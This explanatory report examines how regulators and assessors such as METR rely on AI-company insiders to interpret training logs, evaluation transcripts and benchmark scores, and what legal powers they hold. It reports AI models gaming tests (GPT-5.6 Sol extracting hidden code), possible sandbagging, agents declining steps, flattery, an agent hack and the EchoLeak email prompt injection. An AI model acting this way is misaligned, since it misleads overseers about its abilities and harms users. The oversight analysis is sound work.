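# How regulators rely on AI company insiders to interpret training and evaluation evidence

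## The evidence, the investigators and the insiders

Governments, courts and private testing groups that examine an AI developer (a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) work mostly from records that the developer's own staff made. Suppose an investigator receives a folder of transcripts and a table with a percentage score for each test. Each transcript records the model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, during one run. Neither the transcripts nor the table shows whether these are all the runs or a selection, which version of the model produced them, or whether the model had working tools. The investigator has to ask someone who was there. That person is nearly always an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor of the developer who knows its work first-hand. The insider may be mistaken, and often has a stake in the answer.

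### What a training run leaves behind

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts text better or earns more reward on set tasks. A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Leading developers publish little about their training runs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 among the models whose training data, methods and evaluation protocols remain opaque. The best public information comes from smaller models whose makers release nearly everything, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. With the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the model's training code, data and logs, along with saved versions from every stage of training.

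A configuration file lists a training run's settings, including the model's size, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), and which data files to read and in what order. The data mixture is the material the model is trained on. For the main stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues gathered a pool of 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text and drew from it a mix of about 6 trillion, in which some material may repeat. An investigator who receives only the pool has not seen the mix used for training. Logs record the run update by update. Checkpoints are copies of the model's parameters saved during the run, and they let an outsider test what earlier versions could do.

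Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the score, or reward, guides the next adjustment to the model. The grader can be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, but for open conversation it is often another model. The reward records, which contain the prompts, attempts and scores, are the most direct evidence of which behaviour the developer encouraged.

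An outsider with a complete set of such files can learn a lot without asking anybody. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a new run of one training stage of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family. The researchers started from a saved checkpoint and followed the published configuration through 576 data files in their listed order. They could even explain why the learning rate drops to zero at update 23,842 and stays there for the last 11 of 23,852 updates. The training software computes its schedule from a nominal length of 50 billion tokens, and the researchers confirmed the result in the per-update logs. An investigator who found those zeros in a log without the configuration would have to ask an engineer whether they were a fault.

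Few real runs are so simple. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, including restarts after crashes. They split one middle stage into two parallel runs and merged the results, then ran each later stage several times with different settings. Liu and colleagues likewise combined checkpoints trained on several variants of their data mixture. The records of a single product therefore cover many runs, some of them dead ends, and somebody has to identify which ones led to the model that the public uses.

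Records can also be false. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines a "training transcript" as the settings of a training run, the sequence of its data and a series of checkpoints. Researchers on verification use the term in this sense, which differs from a transcript of a model's actions. A training transcript is not hard to fake, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023); a developer could simply declare that training began from the finished parameters. Repeating parts of the run would expose most such fakes, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. This requires the complete record, which developers rarely hand over.

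### What an evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an agent evaluation into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task and everything else the model receives before it acts. Execution is the loop in which the model writes, calls a tool, receives the result and continues, sometimes for thousands of steps. The outputs are the final answer and its grading.

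The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. (Kirgis and colleagues call this software the scaffold and use "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the test.) The record should include the harness's settings, because the same model can score very differently under another harness. It should also describe elicitation, the effort that the testers put into getting the model's best performance.

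*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with 40 hacking exercises. The agents made ten attempts at each exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They had a Linux machine with a command line and a Python interpreter, and their instructions mentioned cybersecurity tasks but did not say that this was an evaluation. Scores were lower than the testers expected. The transcripts showed that some agents had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scores alone would have suggested a lack of skill. Dubois and colleagues could distinguish this behaviour from a lack of skill because they had the transcripts and knew the set-up. An investigator who receives the logs of somebody else's test has to get the set-up from the people who ran it.

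Most readers see only the written report, in which somebody has already chosen among possible scores. METR (2026), an independent non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other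 benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### The investigators

An investigator's legal position determines what it can demand, and regulators have statutory powers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the rules in California and the European Union. Under California's SB 53, developers above a threshold of computing power must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest must also send the Office summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Each violation can cost them up to a million dollars. In the EU, the AI Office can ask developers for information and for access to test their models, with enforcement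 due from August 2026. Incident reports under the EU's Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed, must include an analysis of the root cause. Insiders therefore write much of what regulators receive under these rules. In California, for example, the regulator receives a summary of the risk assessment, and the developer decides how to word it.

Courts can order the parties to a case to produce documents and can hear witnesses under oath. Legislatures can hold hearings, and many, including the US Congress, can compel witnesses to attend. Public testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have their own technical staff but test unreleased models mostly by agreement with the developer.

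Outside assessors are private or non-profit bodies such as METR. They also examine a developer by agreement and have no legal power to compel anything. An assessor who works inside the company, with access close to that of its staff, is called an embedded evaluator. Assessors can test a released model without anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. To see internal records, assessors need the developer's consent, which comes with conditions. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR said that it had changed no conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that nobody should mistake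 the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most assessors had only the access of an ordinary customer, and that those with more access worked under confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, based partly on how much the assessor relies on the company's own statements. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

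The fullest published accounts of how investigators use insiders come from outside assessors, especially METR, so conclusions about regulators are partly inference. It is safe to infer that regulators face much the same problem of interpretation as METR, because the legal power to obtain a file does not give them the knowledge to understand it. How company staff would behave with regulators is harder to infer, because an engineer who talks freely to visiting researchers may say much less to an official who can fine the company.

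### The insiders and what they supply

Insiders differ in who picked them to speak and in who pays them while they do.

| Insider | Who chooses them | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Company witness | The developer | The developer |
| Working researcher in an interview | The investigator, usually by request to the developer | The developer |
| Former employee | The investigator, or the person's own decision | Somebody else, though shares in the developer may remain |
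| Whistleblower | The person's own decision | Usually the developer, at the time of the disclosure |

The categories overlap, since a former employee can also be a whistleblower. Investigators can easily miss the difference between a company witness and a working researcher, because asking for "someone who knows the evaluation" lets the developer choose whom to send. Whistleblowers run the greatest personal risk, which is why SB 53 and the EU rules forbid retaliation against them.

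An insider may supply a document, a fact about a document, or a judgement about what the document shows. Brundage and colleagues list the documents that an auditor might ask for, including checkpoint histories, training-run records, test prompts, scoring rubrics and board minutes. Insiders give facts about documents in interviews, casual conversation and statements signed by management. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer that something is true, for example that a set of records is complete. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". The answers did not change METR's measurements, but according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), they raised its confidence that its results were not misleading.

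*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, attested that they were unredacted, and let METR ask nine of its researchers for their impressions of the agents' behaviour.

Investigators need different checks for documents, facts about documents, and judgements. They can check a document by comparing it with other copies or with the system that produced it. To check a fact about a document, such as how someone selected the transcripts, they need to see the larger set the transcripts came from. Checking a judgement takes a second person competent to make one, and few such people work outside the developers.

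Regulators can ask whether an insider's account is correct (its reliability) and whether it leans towards an interest (its partiality). That interest may be the employer's or the insider's own. For example, a researcher may be proud of a safeguard she built, or a former employee may bear a grudge.

An account can be inaccurate and still be impartial, or the reverse. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Their first reading was wrong but favoured nobody. If a company witness told a legislative committee only that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, the statement would be accurate, because METR published that figure. But it would leave out the 270-hour figure and METR's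 warning that no estimate was robust, and these omissions would make the model look less capable and better understood than METR found it.

A second source will often catch a factual error but may miss a slanted selection of facts, because each statement can be accurate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to learn who in a company is responsible for what, how it produces its documents, and what incentives the people who wrote them had.

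## Why training and evaluation records need an interpreter

To produce a statement such as "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours", people decided which records to keep, chose some of them to study, named them, turned them into a score and explained what the score meant. An outsider may need any of these decisions explained. The outsider can check some explanations with access to the released model alone, but others require the developer's logs, and a few would require repeating part of the training.

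### Which records exist

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information an investigator needs to find out why an agent caused harm, or to reproduce the event. The table shows which of these items only the developer holds, assuming the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If another company runs the agent, that company will have some of the logs. The paper discusses who holds some of the items, and the table's other answers are inferences from how such products work.

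| Information | Does only the developer hold it? |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts | No, the user has them too |
| The system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation) | Usually, though some developers publish theirs |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Partly: others may have the originals, but the logs show what reached the model |
| Logs of each component of the harness | Yes |
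| The model's full reasoning traces | Yes |
| The model's responses and actions | Partly: the user sees the answer but may not see every step |
| Timestamps, session identifiers and other log metadata | Mostly |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes, apart from published summaries |
| System artefacts, such as the harness's code | Yes |
| Exact model version and run settings | Mostly |
| Access to the same version of the model, for a re-run | Yes, once it is no longer on sale |
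| The tools' identity, version, functions, manuals and access requirements | No, much of this is public |
| Personal data and settings stored in the tools | Partly: the user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had |
| The tools' state and errors during the event | Only if the developer runs the tool, such as its own browser |

Even the developer may no longer have these records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A missing log may therefore have expired or never existed, or the developer may be withholding it. An outsider with access to the storage system and its deletion records could tell these cases apart, but an outsider without that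 access has to trust whoever did the search.

### How staff select and label the records

Somebody then chooses which records or tests to report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, includes results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. OpenAI plotted results for 30 of them, which it described as the most interesting and diverse of the smaller ones. Whether a competition is interesting is a matter of opinion, and a different selection might have given a different score. An outsider with the released model and the full list could run the other 45, but the agent gets at least 24 hours and a specialised processor for each attempt, so the check would be expensive.

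A selection of internal records is harder to check because an outsider cannot generate the records left out. The investigator needs an index of the full set or permission to sample from it. The same issue arose with OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

Even in public documents, labels can make test results hard to interpret. OpenAI ran the safety tests in the GPT-5 system card at the model's maximum "verbosity", a setting that controls how much it writes. This was higher than the "high" option that outside programmers could select. OpenAI's launch announcement reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, using the "medium" setting. OpenAI acknowledged that verbosity affects results, so two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ without either being wrong. Outsiders could try to reproduce the launch score, but they could not select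 the maximum setting used for the safety tests.

The name "GPT-5" was also ambiguous, because it covered several models. Lucas Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, confirmed that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that its report should have specified this. He pointed readers to OpenAI's system card, which was clearer. But an outsider needs an internal glossary or a member of staff to interpret a label that exists only inside a company, such as the agent name "PHASEONE" that METR misread.

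### How METR arrived at three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR computes a time horizon from a set of software tasks. It knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly because it paid contractors to do them. The model attempts every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is exactly one half. METR picks the values of h and b that best match the results.

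For a strong model, the estimate of h depends most on the longest tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, its success rate never falls to half within the data, so h has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the longest tasks tested. Changing a few marks on long tasks can then change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Before fitting the curve, METR's staff must decide which successes are genuine. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one intermediate submission, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so some of the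 choices that affect the score are made before the first run.

METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) describes how it looked for cheating by an earlier model. A monitor built on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed few cases. METR counted the 14 runs, roughly 4% of the total, as failures, which lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

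The same decision had a far greater effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure would place the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only the figure would not know that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the "failed" tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat.

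Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A regulator who saw this figure without knowing that it included cheating might conclude that OpenAI had a model that could do more than a month's work by itself, far ahead of its competitors.

METR's remaining option was to discard the cheating attempts, which gives an estimate of 71 hours. This estimate rests on the least data, because discarding those attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of its confidence interval is more than five working years. A reader who didn't know this might trust the estimate more than either extreme, because it looks like a sensible compromise.

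In this example the interpreter was METR, an outside assessor that ran the test itself. Other researchers can check some of its work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data for 26 AI models with alternative curves. METR's type of curve fits worst for mid-strength models from the GPT-4 period, while the three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. This check required the length of each task and the result of each run. To check whether a run was rightly marked as cheating, researchers would also need the transcript and the task's rules. When a developer runs the evaluation, its staff make all these decisions, and a regulator who wants to repeat them needs the same material from the company.

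### Why the model behaved as it did

The next question is usually about causes. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories why Copilot had followed the instructions. It may have misclassified the hidden text as a request from the user, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. To investigate further, an outsider would need the logs, the model's reasoning traces, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

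Those records might still leave the question open, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Sometimes the insiders do not know the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. This was only a hypothesis, although OpenAI's staff were the people best placed to form one. The direct way to test it is to retrain the model without some of the changes, and only OpenAI had the data and checkpoints to do that.

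Regulators will have to judge explanations of this kind. Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not yet said how developers should do the root-cause analysis that its Code of Practice requires, or what information they should use. Until the EU does, the developer largely decides what counts as an adequate explanation.

### What would have happened under other conditions

A score describes performance under one set of conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games.

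The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses a feature called compaction to shorten long conversations.

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At "max", the model scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, so changing the harness alone raised the score by almost 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in that harness.

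Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its own developer designed. An official who wants to know which company has the stronger model should look at the Standard score. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for estimating what Astra can do when its developer sets it up properly.

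Readers easily confuse a model's improvement with the effect of its harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, scored in a different harness, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had itself published that comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

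Insiders had explained the effect of the harness several weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI's staff examined its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep working out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of earlier moves. When the staff retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

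OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it turned a poor result into a better one. But outsiders could test it, because OpenAI sells access to both settings and ARC Prize publishes its testing code. ARC Prize later found that the same features had a large effect in its own runs with Astra. ARC Prize can confirm the higher score, but it cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between requests, so it doesn't know what information the model retained.

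This check worked because the settings were public. If a developer keeps a better harness for internal use, an outsider has to learn that it exists and then get permission to run it.

### The assurance questions about GPT-5

METR met this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. Its published conclusions rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, an early case of an assessor relying on a developer in this way. In the evaluation, which OpenAI describes in its system card, METR tested gpt-5-thinking over three weeks and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them strategically about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control.

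These conclusions would not hold if the model had performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitoring model read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But METR's staff found that the tested model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was doing. They thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine the tests, though doing so undetected would require an unlikely jump in ability. METR ruled out such a jump partly because of background information from OpenAI.

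The exact wording of the questions is not public. Sato listed the checklist's "specific language" among METR's redactions and said none of them affected its conclusions. The system card gives the assumptions METR wanted to confirm and summarises some of OpenAI's answers. The last column of the table explains why METR could not settle each point by testing the model.

| What METR needed to know | OpenAI's answer, in summary | Why testing could not settle it |
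|---|---|---|
| Did training give the model a reason to hide information, or otherwise make METR's results misleading? | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A model trained to hide its reasoning could produce the same harmless-looking transcripts as an honest one |
| Was there reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or to sabotage research? | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no particular reason why the reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed | A model that was good at sandbagging could score low on a test of this very ability, and OpenAI held the compute figures |
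| Did METR's results agree with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen? | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR could not try tools it had never heard of or read results it had not received |

With more access, an outsider could check some of these answers. The reward records would show whether OpenAI had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and an outsider could compare OpenAI's internal test results with METR's to see whether any contradicted them. An answer such as "we know of no evidence" is harder to check, because its value depends on who answered and how many colleagues they asked.

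METR rarely works without a developer's help. Of the 22 assessments that METR lists up to September 2026, it marks 19 as partnerships.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it added a question about whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage safety work or security at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model performed no security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast of future models.

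One of OpenAI's earlier answers changed in a useful way. For GPT-5, OpenAI had stated that it knew of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance. For the later model, it stated that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which could then try them. METR also published a warning that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true.

In 2026 assessors gained more material to compare with the developer's account. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, and it could also assess what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Two months later METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Again using non-public material, METR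 decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It could disagree because it had the argument and some of the evidence, whereas the GPT-5 checklist had given it mainly OpenAI's assertions.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its harness, reports of internal incidents and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR could compare some of the answers with the behaviour it observed, but it still depended largely on OpenAI for the claim that the company had not trained the model to conceal its reasoning.

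### Whether better documentation would be enough

Much of this dependence seems to result from poor documentation. If developers recorded every setting, defined every label and published every scoring rule, investigators might not need anyone to explain them. The researchers who repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 found the reason for a strange learning rate in the published configuration, without help from the model's engineers. ARC Prize labels each score with its harness, so a careful reader can see why Astra has two scores.

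Better reporting formats would extend this to other benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard display of the results that different organisations report for a model. Its example page for GPT-5 separates the developer's results from third-party results and shows how far the scores on each benchmark diverge. A regulator with such a page would notice a discrepancy at once, but would need a record of the verbosity setting, or somebody who remembered it, to learn that the setting was the cause.

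Good documentation could answer most questions about labels, selection rules and scoring if it is complete. Investigators cannot confirm from the documents alone that none are missing, because an omitted file is detectable only if another file refers to it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. They also argue that developers have good reason to keep many safety and security details confidential, and that interpreting these details takes expert judgement.

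An independent specialist with the same files as the developer's staff could interpret many of them, and thorough documentation would make this much easier. Documentation would help less with questions about causes, since even OpenAI's own staff could offer only a hypothesis about why GPT-4o flattered users. Questions about conditions the records don't cover often require a new experiment, as they did for ARC-AGI-3.

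Documents also contain only what the people who wrote them knew at the time. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it had been testing was the final one. The next day, METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. Even a perfect description of the settings might not have revealed the bug. METR needed someone at OpenAI to notice it and pass on a warning.

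## How the law obtains explanations from company staff

OpenAI voluntarily warned METR about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Regulators, courts and legislatures can often demand an answer, and a false one can carry legal penalties. But they usually address the demand to the company, which then picks who will speak for it.

| Who asks | Who answers | In what form | Duty of truth | Role of lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
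| European Commission, under the AI Act | The company's legal representatives | Documents and information, normally in writing | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | May answer for the company |
| US Federal Trade Commission | The company, a person it designates, or a named individual | Documents, written answers, oral testimony | Oath, backed by criminal law | May sit with the witness and object |
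| State attorney general | Usually the company | Mostly documents and data | Depends on the state's law | Normally prepare the response |
| US congressional committee | Whoever the company sends, or a named witness | Briefing, interview, deposition or hearing | Criminal law, with an oath at the more formal stages | May advise the witness |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Whoever the company sends, or a named witness | Public or private hearing | Punishment for contempt of parliament | May advise, if the committee agrees |
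| Opponent in a US lawsuit | A person the company designates, or a named employee | Deposition (questioning before trial) | Oath | Attend and may object |

### Requests from the European Commission

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong answer.

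People with legal authority to represent the company, such as its directors, answer the Commission's requests. Lawyers may answer for them, but the company remains fully responsible for the answers. Suppose the Commission asks why a developer left 30 runs out of an evaluation. The engineer who made the decision might explain it to a manager, who explains it to a lawyer, who writes two paragraphs for the Commission. If the paragraphs are unclear, the Commission can send another request, but Article 91 gives it no right to question the engineer.

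The neighbouring articles also give the Commission no power to interview staff. Article 92 covers the Commission's own tests of a model, and Article 93 lets it order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. A company could still agree to send an engineer to a structured dialogue.

The Commission has stronger powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Article 68 lets it interview anyone who consents and record the conversation. Article 69 lets officials ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents during an inspection of a company's premises. The Commission can fine the company up to 1% of its annual turnover if it doesn't correct a wrong answer in time. These powers apply to an AI model only when it is part of a large platform or search engine, as Grok is on X.

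Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Because negligence is enough, a company could be fined for passing on an engineer's careless guess even if its lawyers believed it. It is less clear whether a misleading remark in the structured dialogue could lead to a fine, since the warning about fines in Article 91 is part of the formal request.

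The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and issued its first binding requests that month. Christoph had argued that routine requests to every company that signed the EU's Code of Practice would reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. Companies outside the Code can expect more questions because, according to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the AI Office will understand less about how those companies comply.

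The AI Office also needs people who can judge the replies. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. An official who lacks the time or expertise to test a company's technical answer may have to accept it.

### Demands from American agencies

A civil investigative demand is an order for information that a US agency can issue without first going to a judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can use one to obtain documents, written answers and oral testimony. The company gives its written answers under oath. When it produces documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has handed over everything the demand covers. OpenAI's attestation to METR about the Hugging Face transcripts was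 similar, but a false sworn statement to the FTC can be a crime.

To get testimony from the company itself, the FTC lists the topics, and the company chooses one or more people to testify about them. The FTC can also name a particular engineer. Either kind of witness may bring a lawyer, who can object to questions about privileged material, mostly confidential communication with lawyers for legal advice. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

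In July 2023 the Washington Post published one such demand, a 20-page document in which the FTC asked OpenAI to describe its training data, how it refined its models and how it assessed their risks before release. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was conducting a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders rarely learn which employees answered or what they said.

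It is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a US agency, even when not under oath. A false statement is material if it could influence a decision. A misleading answer that is literally true is harder to punish. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked Bronston, a businessman testifying under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held that he had not committed perjury, because it was the lawyer's job to ask a follow-up question.

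An investigator who is given a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon needs to know enough to ask how the testers counted cheating. EU law relies less on the investigator's knowledge, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer as well as a false one.

State attorneys general can also demand information. On 24 August 2026, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence or testify, covers all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI must document its safety protocols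 and records of model behaviour, and establish what damage the attack caused.

Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. He would probably need to compare what OpenAI told the public about its controls with what its staff knew to show deception. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI ...". Documents could show when OpenAI ran its tests and what warnings its staff wrote down, but Marshall may need testimony to learn how the staff understood those warnings.

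Earlier that month, Alabama and 14 other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. Without such a letter, a developer may delete logs on its normal schedule. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give relevant authorities a technical report. An attorney general would then have the raw records and the company's account of them, written after the event.

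### Briefings and testimony in Congress

Congress often starts with a request. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (3 August 2026) reported that Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Republican and Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for a briefing on the attack. The company usually chooses who represents it at a briefing. Its representatives do not normally take an oath, and there may be no transcript. They may speak more freely in this setting, but the public cannot check what the members heard.

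If a briefing is not enough, a committee can subpoena a named person to a hearing or deposition. At a House deposition, the witness may bring a personal lawyer but lawyers for other people may not attend, so an engineer with her own lawyer could answer without her employer's lawyer in the room. Committees also claim the right to decide whether to respect legal privilege, though in practice they often respect it.

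### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 also covers voluntary statements. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The largest developers must also not mislead the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

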